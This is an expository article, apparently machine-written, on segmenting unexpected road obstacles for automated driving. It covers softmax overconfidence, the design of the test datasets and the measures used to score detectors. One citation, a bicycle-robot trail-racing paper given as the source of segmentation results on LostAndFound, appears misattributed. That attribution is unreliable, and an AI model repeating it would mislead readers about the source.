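# Anomaly segmentation of unexpected road obstacles for automated driving

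## What the task is and why ordinary road segmentation misses unknown objects

Anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking the pixels in an image that belong to a kind of object absent from the vision system's training. Its best-known application is automated driving. A car's software commonly interprets camera images using semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns each pixel to one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. This short list doesn't cover everything that appears on roads, so the network has no correct label for lost cargo or a stray animal. Researchers therefore add a second output, a per-pixel score that should be high wherever an object fits none of the classes.

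The list usually comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). They filmed from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and had annotators outline the regions of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The annotators used 30 classes, and 19 were left for evaluation after the rare ones were dropped. Two of the 19 cover people (person and rider), six cover vehicles (car, truck, bus, train, bicycle and motorcycle), and eleven cover the surroundings (road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, traffic sign, traffic light, pole, vegetation, terrain and sky). Most work on road anomalies uses these 19 as the "known classes".

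### A crate on the lane

Suppose a wooden crate has fallen off a lorry and lies in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The camera delivers an image, and the network computes 19 numbers for each pixel, one per class. These raw outputs are the logits; a higher logit means more support for that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to z₁₉ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉))

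Each pixel is labeled with its most probable class. For example, a pixel in the middle of the crate might have logits of 5 for road, 2 for wall, 1 for truck and −2 for each of the other sixteen classes. Softmax would then give road 92 percent, wall just under 5 and truck just under 2, so the pixel would be labeled road.

The 19 probabilities always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. If all 19 logits drop by ten, the support for every class falls sharply, but the probability of road is still 92 percent.

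A network could in principle indicate uncertainty by spreading its probability evenly, at about 5 percent per class, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to do so on strange objects. Training raises the probability of the correct class at each labelled pixel, and every pixel used has one of the 19 labels. Cityscapes also has a group of labels called void, one of which, "dynamic", covers movable things such as animals, luggage, chairs and tables, but training skips void pixels. In the networks that Cordts and colleagues trained themselves, these pixels produced no gradient, which is the signal that corrects a network's weights. If a network classified a suitcase in a training image as road, training would therefore not correct the mistake.

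According to *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a network can ignore an unknown object, absorb it into the background or force it into the nearest known class. For a car, mislabelling a crate as road is worse than mislabelling it as wall, because the segmentation then shows no obstacle in the lane.

### Why the confidence stays high

A low top probability can't be counted on to reveal the crate, because a network's confidence can rise on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function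 of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor t, it moves far from the training data and eventually stays within a single region, where each logit takes the form aₖt + bₖ. Almost always, one class has the steepest slope, so its lead over the others grows without limit and softmax gives it a probability approaching one.

This theorem may not apply well to a crate on the road. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence on images cannot grow without limit, because pixel values have a maximum. A crate is also not far from the training data in the theorem's sense, since it consists of ordinary browns and greys in the middle of an ordinary road. The theorem shows that novelty does not lower confidence by itself, but confidence on real obstacles has to be measured.

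In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained two standard segmentation networks on Cityscapes and ran them on 1,111 images from LostAndFound, a dataset of real obstacles on German roads. With the classes merged into three (traversable, non-traversable and background), DeepLabV3+ labelled 60.2 percent of the obstacle pixels as traversable, and SegFormer-B0 69.4 percent. With all 19 classes, the two networks ranged from 63 to 77 percent. Softmax confidence did little to help find these errors. To reach a 95 percent true-positive rate by filtering out low-confidence pixels, both networks needed a cut-off of 1.0, the maximum, which leaves no room for tuning. SegFormer is a transformer and is not piecewise linear, so the problem extends beyond the networks covered by the theorem.

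These percentages probably overstate the failure of a well-trained system. Jenelten and colleagues used only 200 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and the two networks were baselines for their own method, which put 35 percent of obstacle pixels in the traversable class. But the failure itself was already known. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that rejecting images with a low softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem.

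Adding a twentieth class called "other" can work for inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably built extra class ends up dominating the original ones as a ReLU network's input moves away from that data. The crate, however, is close to the training data. To learn an "other" class that includes crates, a network needs examples of "other", and somebody has to choose them without knowing which objects will turn up on the road.

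### The score map and its threshold

The usual approach keeps the 19 classes unchanged and adds an anomaly score for each pixel. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, write this as a function s that takes an image x of H by W pixels and returns an anomaly score map of H by W real numbers. The simplest score is one minus the highest softmax probability, which is only 0.08 for the crate pixel above. Another option is the highest logit with its sign reversed, which keeps the overall level of the logits that softmax removes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) found that this score detects anomalies in driving scenes far better than the softmax score.

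A threshold δ turns the real-valued anomaly scores into a decision the car can act on. Every pixel that scores above δ goes into the anomaly mask. If δ is too low, the mask may include shadows and manhole covers as well as the crate, and if it is too high, the mask misses the crate. The mask can then overwrite the ordinary segmentation. *DriveOSS* (2026) applies the idea to laser scanner points, moving those above the threshold to an outlier class while all others keep their known-class label. The benchmark fixes its threshold on validation data before testing.

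Anomaly scores have no common unit, so a threshold is meaningful only for the method it was set for. For example, *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.99, but it first rescales the components of its score to run from 0 to 1 within each image, so a pixel's score is relative to the rest of that image. Thresholds are also hard to choose. Shoeb and colleagues note that there are rarely enough labelled unknown objects to pick a good threshold δ, and that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, where a small shift changes the result a great deal.

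### What counts as an anomaly

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, defines anomalies as objects that fit none of the class definitions in the training data. A cow on the road is an anomaly, since none of the 19 classes covers animals. The paper explicitly excludes a car painted in a colour that no training image contains, because it is still a car, even though it may well confuse a network.

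That rule depends on classes having clear boundaries, and some do not. Cityscapes labels a van as a car if its body is continuous, and as a truck if its body is separate from the driver's cabin. Both vans are therefore known objects, because the labelling rules cover them. A motor rickshaw has a cabin and passengers like a car, but its three wheels and handlebars suggest a motorcycle, so it could be an odd car or a new kind of object. Chan and colleagues use cars, vans and rickshaws as their example of a fuzzy boundary. They also mention the difficulty of void regions, whose objects may have appeared without a label in the network's training images and so are not strictly unseen.

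They responded by adding a second task, obstacle segmentation, whose goal is to find the regions of the road surface that a car cannot drive over, whatever occupies them. The rickshaw is no longer ambiguous under this definition, because it is an obstacle if it stands in the lane. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, also describe a fallen tree as an obstacle rather than an anomaly, because its class (vegetation) is familiar and only its position is wrong.

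| In the image | Anomaly? | Road obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on the lane | yes | yes |
| Cow in a field beside the road | yes | no |
| Car in an unfamiliar colour, stopped on the lane | no | yes |
| Tree lying across the road | no | yes |
| Motor rickshaw on the lane | disputed | yes |
| Patch of darker asphalt | no | no |

The obstacle task, in the right-hand column, is the one that matters for braking, and Chan and colleagues call it the more practical of the two. However, it requires a person or another system to identify the road area first. The two tasks overlap more in the data than their definitions suggest, because the obstacles chosen for the benchmark, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, would also count as anomalies.

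The asphalt patch in the last row illustrates a different problem, a change in how familiar things look. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates semantic shift, the appearance of new classes, from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on daytime images and used at night. Driving researchers often call this domain shift, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats the two terms as equivalent. Networks trained on Cityscapes are prone to this problem because the dataset's makers deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow. On a snowy road, high anomaly scores may spread across the whole surface even though every object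 in view belongs to a known class. Such scores are useful as a warning that the network is outside its familiar conditions, but the vehicle should not brake as if they marked a real obstacle.

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" only for a rare instance within the known distribution, such as an atypical vehicle, and call objects of unknown categories "out-of-distribution". This is nearly the reverse of the benchmark's usage, which does not count an atypical vehicle as an anomaly. Huang and colleagues add that in video research "anomaly" often means abnormal behaviour, such as a traffic violation. From here on, "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution object" both mean an object that fits none of the known classes. A road obstacle is any object on the drivable surface, known or not, and domain shift is a change of camera, country,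 road surface, light or weather without any new kind of object.

### What a map of pixels adds

A simpler monitor could give each image a single score and raise an alarm when the score is high. That might work for fog or a dirty lens, but it is poorly suited to an obstacle such as a crate, partly because of the obstacle's size. In the LostAndFound test images, the average obstacle covers 0.08 percent of the picture by Chan and colleagues' count, or about 1,700 of 2.1 million pixels. Averaging over the whole image can easily hide such a small signal. Even a correct alarm would not show whether the object is in the car's own lane, in the next one or on the verge, and each location calls for a different manoeuvre.

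Object detectors mark the position of each object they find with a rectangle. As Huang and colleagues describe the task, a standard detector also assigns each object to one of a set of predefined categories. A detector trained only on cars and pedestrians has no category for a crate, and if it draws no rectangle around one, its output is the same as if the road were empty.

Thresholding the score map gives the object's position and outline in the image. Software can combine these with the camera's geometry to work out whether the object blocks the car's path and whether there is room to pass. The outline gives the object's size only in pixels, so a small box nearby and a large one far away can look alike until the distance is known.

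The mask does not identify the object, so Zhang and colleagues point out that a deer and a fallen mattress may both be labelled "unknown", even though only the deer is alive and could be hurt in a collision. Their system ranks each pixel by how suitable it is to drive on and how serious contact with it would be, without naming objects.

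## How the test datasets were built and labelled

To test an anomaly score, researchers need road images that contain unfamiliar objects, with each object's outline marked. Ordinary driving footage contains few such objects, so since 2016 several groups have built their own test datasets, most of which correct a fault in an earlier one. They have put objects on real roads, pasted them into photographs, rendered them in a simulator and collected pictures from the web.

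### Objects placed on German roads

The earliest test dataset, LostAndFound, came from the carmaker Daimler and two German universities. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (*Lost and Found*, 2016) put objects such as a pallet, a tyre, a football and a toy car on the road and filmed them from a moving car with a stereo camera. They recorded 112 videos and labelled every tenth frame, for a total of 2,104 images. The annotators outlined the obstacles closely and the free road surface only roughly, and left the rest of each image unlabelled.

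Pinggera and colleagues needed the images to test a detector that used no classes. It compared the two camera views to find patches standing up from the road surface, and objects less than 5 centimetres high did not count as hazards. Such a detector treats a child on the road like any other obstacle, which probably explains why the dataset includes children and bicycles as obstacles. The labels became a problem when other researchers began using LostAndFound for anomaly segmentation, because Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. A network that recognises a child as a person should give the child a low anomaly score, but under the LostAndFound labels that low score counts as a miss.

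Chan and colleagues therefore removed the images of children and bicycles, and those with invalid annotations, from the test set. The cleaned version, LostAndFound-NoKnown, keeps 1,043 of the 1,203 images and 1,709 of the 1,864 labelled obstacles.

Published counts of the object types differ. Pinggera and colleagues list 37 types, 35 of which appear in the test set, including nine that are not in the training set. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, lists 42 and sorts them into groups such as random hazards, humans, and "emotional hazards" like toys and animals. Chan and colleagues give nine types for the test set, or seven after cleaning, but they may be counting broader groups.

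The test set has less variety than its 1,043 images suggest. Many are neighbouring frames of one video, showing the same objects at almost the same distance, so the set amounts to far fewer independent tests. All the images show clear weather, and the camera setup is the one used for Cityscapes, which makes the streets look much like the training data. The unlabelled background can also distort the scores. When Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) scored their detector on whole images in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, it flagged a rubbish bin. The detector was arguably right, since Cityscapes has no class for bins, but this counted as a false alarm because the bin had no obstacle label.

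### Objects pasted into photographs

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) addressed the shortage of objects by pasting them into existing images. For the Fishyscapes Static test set, they cut out objects of twelve classes, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes, from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and laid them over Cityscapes validation images. A program chose sizes and positions at random, but made mammals more likely to appear in the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. The pasted objects were also processed to match the look of the Cityscapes camera. Some images were given artificial fog, because otherwise entrants could have cheated by comparing each test image with the original photograph to find the objects. The set has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones for validation.

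A second set, Fishyscapes Web, takes its objects from images recently uploaded to the web and was designed to change every three months. Entrants submit a program instead of results, so the organisers can test an old detector on objects that were not online when its developers finished it. This guards against detectors that have only learned the objects in one test set.

Blum and colleagues also corrected part of LostAndFound. They labelled the whole of each image, marking known classes as background and anything doubtful as void, which excludes it from scoring. They dropped the sequences with children and bikes and kept only some frames from the repetitive videos. The resulting dataset, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images, with the two sets taken from different locations.

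The benchmark contains both pasted and real objects, and how well a detector did on the pasted ones was a poor guide to how well it did on the real ones. One detector, which estimates how common a pixel's internal features are in the training data, reached an average precision of 62 out of 100 on Static but only 4 on the real obstacles. Some of that gap is because the real obstacles are much smaller. Assigning scores at random would give an average precision of 2.5 on Static and 0.3 on the real images.

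The pasting probably accounts for some of the rest. Between the March and June 2019 editions of Fishyscapes Web, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended in the objects, and the same detector fell from 79 to 42. The objects had also changed, and several other detectors improved, so the drop only suggests that the blending had an effect.

### Simulated objects and held-out classes

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* argues against making test images by pasting objects into street photographs. The light on a pasted object comes from a different direction than the light on the street around it, the object often stands at an odd angle, and its edges can show. Forensic software already uses such traces to detect manipulated photographs, and an anomaly detector could use them to score well without learning what belongs on a road.

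The paper introduces its own benchmark, Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS), which has two datasets. One of them, StreetHazards, is made with the driving simulator CARLA, which renders the foreign object together with the street so that its lighting and perspective match the scene. Networks learn twelve classes from 5,125 images of three simulated towns. They are then tested on 1,500 images from two other towns, with anomalies drawn from 250 three-dimensional models, including kangaroos, pirate ships, grandfather clocks and a space shuttle. The paper cautions that the objects may not have their true size or appear where they would in nature, and these errors might still give them away even though the lighting does not.

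The other dataset, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and treats three ordinary classes as anomalies: motorcycles, bicycles and trains. It excludes all images containing these vehicles from the training and validation data, which leaves 6,280 images for training. The 810 images with these vehicles form the test set. The vehicles were already in the photographs, so nobody had to place or paste anything. The images include snow, rain and night scenes.

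However, these vehicles are anomalies only for a network trained on the reduced data. A network trained on Cityscapes has seen all three. Chan and colleagues left BDD-Anomaly out of their experiments for this reason and because they found known objects wrongly labelled as trains or bicycles.

### Photographs from the web

To get real objects that no driving dataset covers, Lis and colleagues searched the web for pictures of animals, rocks, lost tyres, rubbish bins and construction equipment on or near roads. They outlined the objects by hand with a selection tool. Their dataset, RoadAnomaly, shows far more kinds of road than LostAndFound, but it has only 60 images. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left it out of its main experiments on the grounds that 60 images are too few to show whether a detector generalises.

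*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) returned to placing objects on roads, in seven scenes chosen to include surfaces and objects that LostAndFound lacks. Both collections were used to build the benchmark that most later work uses.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan around two test sets: RoadAnomaly21 for the anomaly task, where anomalies can appear anywhere in the image, and RoadObstacle21 for the obstacle task.

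RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web with 26 types of anomaly. Chan and colleagues started from RoadAnomaly, discarded images of poor quality or without a clear road scene, corrected the labels and added 68 images. Every image shows a different place and at least one anomaly, such as an animal or an unfamiliar vehicle. The smallest labelled region covers 122 pixels, and the largest covers 883,319, more than a third of its image.

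RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 388 obstacles of 31 types. Chan and colleagues took 222 of the photographs themselves, in Germany and Switzerland, and the other 105 came from the collection in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. The road surfaces include gravel, brick, cracked asphalt, a wet road reflecting the sun, and asphalt strewn with leaves. When several images show the same scene, the obstacle is at a clearly different distance in each. Another 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left these out of their main results because the conditions differ so much from those in Cityscapes.

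Each pixel is labelled as anomaly (or obstacle, depending on the task), normal, or void, and at least three people reviewed every labelled image. Void pixels do not affect a detector's score. In RoadAnomaly21, they cover unknown things that don't matter to a driver, such as mountains, water and street lights, and regions that even a person cannot assign clearly. *Segment Me If You Can*, an online presentation of the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, gives the example of a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and its horses are the anomaly, while the parasols and a chair in the background are void, as are the gaps between parts of the carriage where the street shows through.

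In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is labelled void, so objects there can't count as false alarms, as the rubbish bin did in LostAndFound. Patches of road that look different from the rest, such as a crack or a heap of leaves, are labelled normal, so flagging them lowers a detector's score.

Some methods are very sensitive to the variety of road surfaces in a dataset. The feature-density detector from Fishyscapes reached an average precision of 61.7 on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to domain shift, because a detector built on the statistics of Cityscapes scores gravel or wet brick itself as anomalous.

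In RoadObstacle21, obstacles fill only about 0.12 percent of the image area, normal road fills 39 percent, and the rest is void. The scored pixels therefore include roughly 325 normal pixels for each obstacle pixel. A detector that labelled every pixel normal would be right on 99.7 percent of them, so accuracy is useless as a measure. In RoadAnomaly21, by contrast, anomalies cover almost 14 percent of the image area.

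Anyone can download the test images, but the organisers keep the labels private. Developers run their detector themselves, upload its output and receive scores, which appear on a public leaderboard. Two small labelled sets, of 10 and 30 images, let them check that their software works. Hiding only the labels is a weaker safeguard than hiding the test images too, as Fishyscapes did, because a determined team could label the public images itself. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the community may still overfit to the benchmark, and they warn against treating a good score as a safety guarantee. They say that certifying a system for the road would require at least a larger dataset.

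### Separate objects and categories

The SegmentMeIfYouCan labels do not distinguish neighbouring objects from each other. If two sheep overlap in an image, they form a single labelled region, and a detector gets the same score whether it finds two animals or one large blob. This matters little for an emergency stop, but software that predicts movement has to track each animal separately.

Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, relabelled RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found so that every object has its own outline and number, including each box in a stack. The 262 regions of RoadAnomaly21 became 739 objects, in part because some pictures show flocks with dozens of sheep. In RoadObstacle21 the count rose from 388 to 557, but some of that increase may come from extra images. OoDIS uses 412 images, which matches the 327 standard images plus the 85 taken at night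 or in extreme weather. Results on the two versions of RoadObstacle21 are therefore not directly comparable, even for a detector that ignores individual objects.

OoDIS separates objects but doesn't categorise them, so a sheep and a suitcase carry the same label. PANIC (Panoptic Anomalies In Context), introduced in *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), adds categories. It has about 800 street images containing 4,029 individual objects in 58 categories outside the Cityscapes classes. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a system puts two forklifts from different images into the same new group, even though it has no name for them. Delić, Runtas and colleagues use PANIC this way in *SAFe* (2026) to score a method that groups the anomalies it finds by visual similarity.

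PANIC also separates the void objects of Cityscapes, which a network may have seen without a label, from truly new ones. Its public validation set contains void objects such as rubbish bins, parking meters and monuments. The hidden test set contains objects that are meant to be new to the network, such as electric scooters, recumbent bicycles and forklifts. Developers who tune a detector on the validation images therefore work with easier cases than those it will be scored on.

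### Staged, pasted, simulated or found

| Dataset | Source of the anomalies | Test images | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | placed on the road | 1,203 (NoKnown: 1,043) | public |
| Fishyscapes Static | pasted into photographs | 1,000 | hidden |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | placed on the road | 275 | hidden |
| StreetHazards | simulated | 1,500 | public |
| BDD-Anomaly | ordinary classes held out of training | 810 | public |
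| RoadAnomaly | web photographs | 60 | public |
| RoadAnomaly21 | web photographs | 100 | hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 | placed on the road | 327 | hidden |
| OoDIS | three of the above, relabelled | 787 | hidden |
| PANIC | street recordings | 679 | hidden |

The most dangerous scenes are the hardest to record, because cargo rarely falls off a lorry in front of a research car and dropping it into fast traffic on purpose would be irresponsible. Researchers therefore tend to stage objects where traffic is light. Blum and colleagues report that the LostAndFound images come from small residential streets, industrial areas and big car parks. RoadObstacle21 does include a motorway scene, but there too the researchers chose from the objects available to them, so the test depends on their idea of what might turn up. However, staged objects have real shadows and reflections, and they appear at distances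 where a car could still react.

Pasting obstacles into photographs or simulating the whole scene avoids the danger of placing real obstacles on a road and can supply any number of examples. Both methods also allow systematic tests, such as showing the same object at twenty distances. However, a detector may respond to traces of the production process, such as the seams around a pasted object. Simulated images have no such seams, but the whole street is artificial, so good results have to be confirmed on real photographs.

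Web photographs show real events that no research team could arrange, but they are a biased sample. People photograph and upload what they find remarkable, and the photographer may not have been in a moving car. This partly explains why anomalies cover 14 percent of the image area in RoadAnomaly21 but 0.12 percent in RoadObstacle21. An animal that fills a third of the picture is usually close, and a car approaching at speed would have needed the warning much earlier.

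The remaining option is to search existing driving recordings for anomalies that occurred naturally. Nekrasov and colleagues list one such collection, CODA, which contains 1,500 images from three driving datasets. It marks objects with rectangles instead of outlines, so it can't be used to evaluate segmentation properly. They also note that its objects are relatively common on ordinary streets, while those in their own benchmark are far less typical of street scenes. This is expected, because searching ordinary footage mostly finds moderately unusual things.

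RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown are the most relevant of these datasets to braking, because their obstacles are real, small and on the road. RoadAnomaly21 is a better test of whether a detector works across many kinds of objects and scenery.

### Roads with nothing on them

Nearly all of these test sets consist of images that contain an anomaly. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 has at least one, as does every test image in StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. Blum and colleagues removed the frames without objects from LostAndFound. Some false alarms can still be found in the normal parts of each image, but they aren't enough to estimate how often a detector would raise one during hours of uneventful driving. At ten frames per second, the 327 images of RoadObstacle21 would last 33 seconds, and they come from only eight scenes.

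The share of images that contain an obstacle strongly affects what proportion of a detector's alarms are genuine. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in one image out of a hundred. If every test image contains one obstacle, about 99 percent of its alarms are genuine. Now suppose that on real roads only one frame in 100,000 contains an obstacle. In that many frames, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

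Measuring false alarms properly would take long recordings of ordinary roads, with their manhole covers, tram rails, puddles and shadows. Such recordings are easy to obtain and need little labelling, because any alarm on a road known to be clear is false. CAOS provides images without anomalies (1,031 for StreetHazards and 910 for BDD-Anomaly), but as validation data, so they do not count towards the test scores.

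## How detectors are scored

Benchmarks compare a detector's scores with the labels using two main kinds of measure. Pixel measures show how well the scores separate anomalous pixels from normal ones, and component measures count the whole objects the detector finds and misses. The best detector by one kind of measure is often not the best by the other.

### Pixel measures

Once a threshold turns the scores into a mask, every scored pixel belongs to one of four groups. Flagged pixels are true positives (TP) if they are anomalous and false positives (FP) if they are normal. Unflagged pixels are false negatives (FN) if they are anomalous and true negatives (TN) if they are normal. Three ratios summarise the groups:

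- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags, also called the true positive rate
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels that the detector flags

A lower threshold flags more pixels, so recall and the false positive rate rise and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

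AP = ∫ precision d(recall)

Papers usually give AP on a scale from 0 to 100, and some call it AuPRC. Random scores produce an AP about equal to the percentage of scored pixels that are anomalous, which is 14 on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3 on RoadObstacle21. This makes APs from different datasets hard to compare. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, the softmax score (one minus the highest softmax probability) reached 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21, twice the chance level, and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times the chance level.

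FPR95 describes a single threshold, the one at which the detector flags 95 percent of the anomalous pixels:

FPR95 = lowest false positive rate at any threshold with recall ≥ 95%

Lower values are better. Blum and colleagues report FPR95 next to AP because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

A low false-positive rate can still mean many false-positive pixels. A 1920 by 1080 image with the average proportions of RoadObstacle21, 39 percent scored road and 0.12 percent obstacle, contains about 810,000 road pixels and 2,490 obstacle pixels. The table applies two FPR95 values from the survey by Shoeb and colleagues to this image. One is for RbA, a detector that rejects pixels not covered by any known-class mask, and the other is for the softmax score.

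| At 95% recall | RbA | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 0.08% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle pixels flagged | about 2,365 | about 2,365 |
| Road pixels flagged | about 650 | about 134,500 |
| Precision | 78% | under 2% |

With the softmax score, a sixth of the road would look like an obstacle.

### Why AUROC looks too good

Research on novelty detection often uses another measure, AUROC, which is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* describes it as the probability that an anomalous example gets a higher score than an ordinary one, so random scores give 50 percent. AUROC does not depend on the number of normal pixels, which is very large in road images.

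The softmax score in the table has a recall of 95 percent at a false positive rate of 16.6 percent. If its curve ran in straight lines from the origin to this point and on to the end, its AUROC would be about 89 percent, which looks good even though 98 percent of the pixels flagged at that point are false positives. Published results show the same pattern. In the paper just mentioned, the score based on the highest logit had an AUROC of 92.6 percent and an AP of 5.4 on BDD-Anomaly, and an AUROC of 89.3 percent and an AP of 10.6 on StreetHazards.

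AUROC becomes more misleading as anomalies get rarer. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) tested detectors on two image collections, with about 3 and 7.5 normal pixels for every unknown one. A detector with 95 percent recall and a false positive rate of 16.6 percent would have a precision of 66 percent on the first collection and 43 percent on the second. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be less than 2 percent on RoadObstacle21, which has about 325 normal pixels per obstacle pixel. The paper reports AUROC but adds a measure that penalizes false positives more heavily, the highest value of TP / (TP + FP + FN) over all thresholds.

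Blum and colleagues consider measures based on this curve unsuitable for unbalanced data and rank detectors by AP instead. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that AP is better whenever positives are rare. They prove that both measures are averages of the false positive rate (FPR):

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AP = 1 − q · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

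Here t is the score of a randomly chosen anomalous pixel, E is the average over all such pixels, q is the share of pixels that are normal, and F(t) is the share of all pixels that score above t. When t is high, F(t) is small, so each false positive lowers AP more. Swapping a normal pixel with an anomalous one ranked just below it improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it improves AP more near the top.

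The obstacle pixels with the lowest scores matter a great deal for a car, because they are the first that a mask leaves out. McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses do serious harm, a measure should give more weight to mistakes at low scores, and AP gives more weight to mistakes at high scores. This is a reason to report FPR95 alongside AP, but it does not make AUROC a good guide to false alarms on roads, because judging what share of alarms are genuine still requires precision.

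AP and FPR95 can rank the same detectors differently. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues tested a detector that fills in patches of road and compares them with the photograph. It had an AP of 52.6 and an FPR95 of 47.1 percent. Another detector, which reconstructs the whole image from its class labels, had a worse AP of 37.2 but a far better FPR95 of 4.7 percent. The road-filling detector evidently gives most obstacle pixels high scores but a minority very low ones.

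Papers also differ in how they combine images. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set before computing any measure, while the paper that introduced StreetHazards computes each measure per image and averages the results to save memory. Pooling is the stricter test of a detector that must work with one fixed threshold. For example, an obstacle might score 0.6 and the road 0.5 in a bright image, and 0.4 and 0.3 in a dark one. Each image gives a perfect result on its own, but no single threshold catches both obstacles without also flagging the road in the bright image.

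### Component measures

Pixel measures give large objects more weight. If the 2,490 obstacle pixels in the example belong to a tyre of 2,400 pixels and a stone of 90, a detector that finds the whole tyre but misses the stone has a recall of 96 percent. Real obstacles in RoadObstacle21 vary even more in size, from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest counts as much as 4,300 of the smallest.

Chan and colleagues therefore added measures that count each region once. A component is a group of anomalous pixels that touch each other, corners included. For a labelled component k, let P be all the predicted components that overlap it, taken together, and let A be the pixels of all other labelled components. The adjusted overlap, sIoU, is

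sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and "\ A" excludes the pixels in A. Without that exclusion, the formula would give the ordinary intersection over union (IoU). The exclusion matters when one predicted region covers two neighbouring obstacles. In an example from the benchmark paper, one such obstacle has an ordinary IoU of 22 percent, because the region also covers its neighbour, but an sIoU of 68 percent. Chan and colleagues justify the exclusion by arguing that locating obstacles matters more for a car than counting them.

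The second component measure, positive predictive value (PPV), applies to a predicted component p. It is the share of its pixels that lie on any labelled anomaly, with K standing for all labelled anomalous pixels:

PPV(p) = |p ∩ K| / |p|

A cut-off τ turns both measures into counts. A labelled component is found (TP) if its sIoU is above τ and missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is τ or lower. The F1 score combines the counts:

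F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and this average is the component F1.

Suppose a detector flags 80 of an obstacle's 100 pixels, plus 20 road pixels right next to them. The sIoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and the PPV is 80/100, or 0.80. The obstacle therefore counts as found at τ = 0.5 but missed at τ = 0.7. The predicted region never counts as a false alarm, since 0.80 is above all eleven cut-offs. If this were the whole test set, F1 would be 1 at nine cut-offs and 0 at the other two, for an average of 0.82.

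A "missed" obstacle may therefore be one that the detector found but outlined badly, which could still be enough to make a car brake. To distinguish these from obstacles missed entirely, Chan and colleagues also counted the obstacles with no flagged pixels. Many of these were among the smallest.

F1 also weights missed obstacles and false alarms equally, although they are not equally bad for a driver, so the separate counts are more informative. The best detector in the original RoadObstacle21 comparison, which was trained on stand-in objects to be uncertain about unfamiliar ones, had an AP of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8 percent. At τ = 0.5, it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms in 327 images.

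### When the rankings disagree

In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, AP and component F1 rank two detectors differently on RoadObstacle21. RbA has the highest AP of all the detectors listed. A likelihood-ratio method, which judges whole segments proposed by a large pretrained model, has a slightly lower AP but a much higher component F1.
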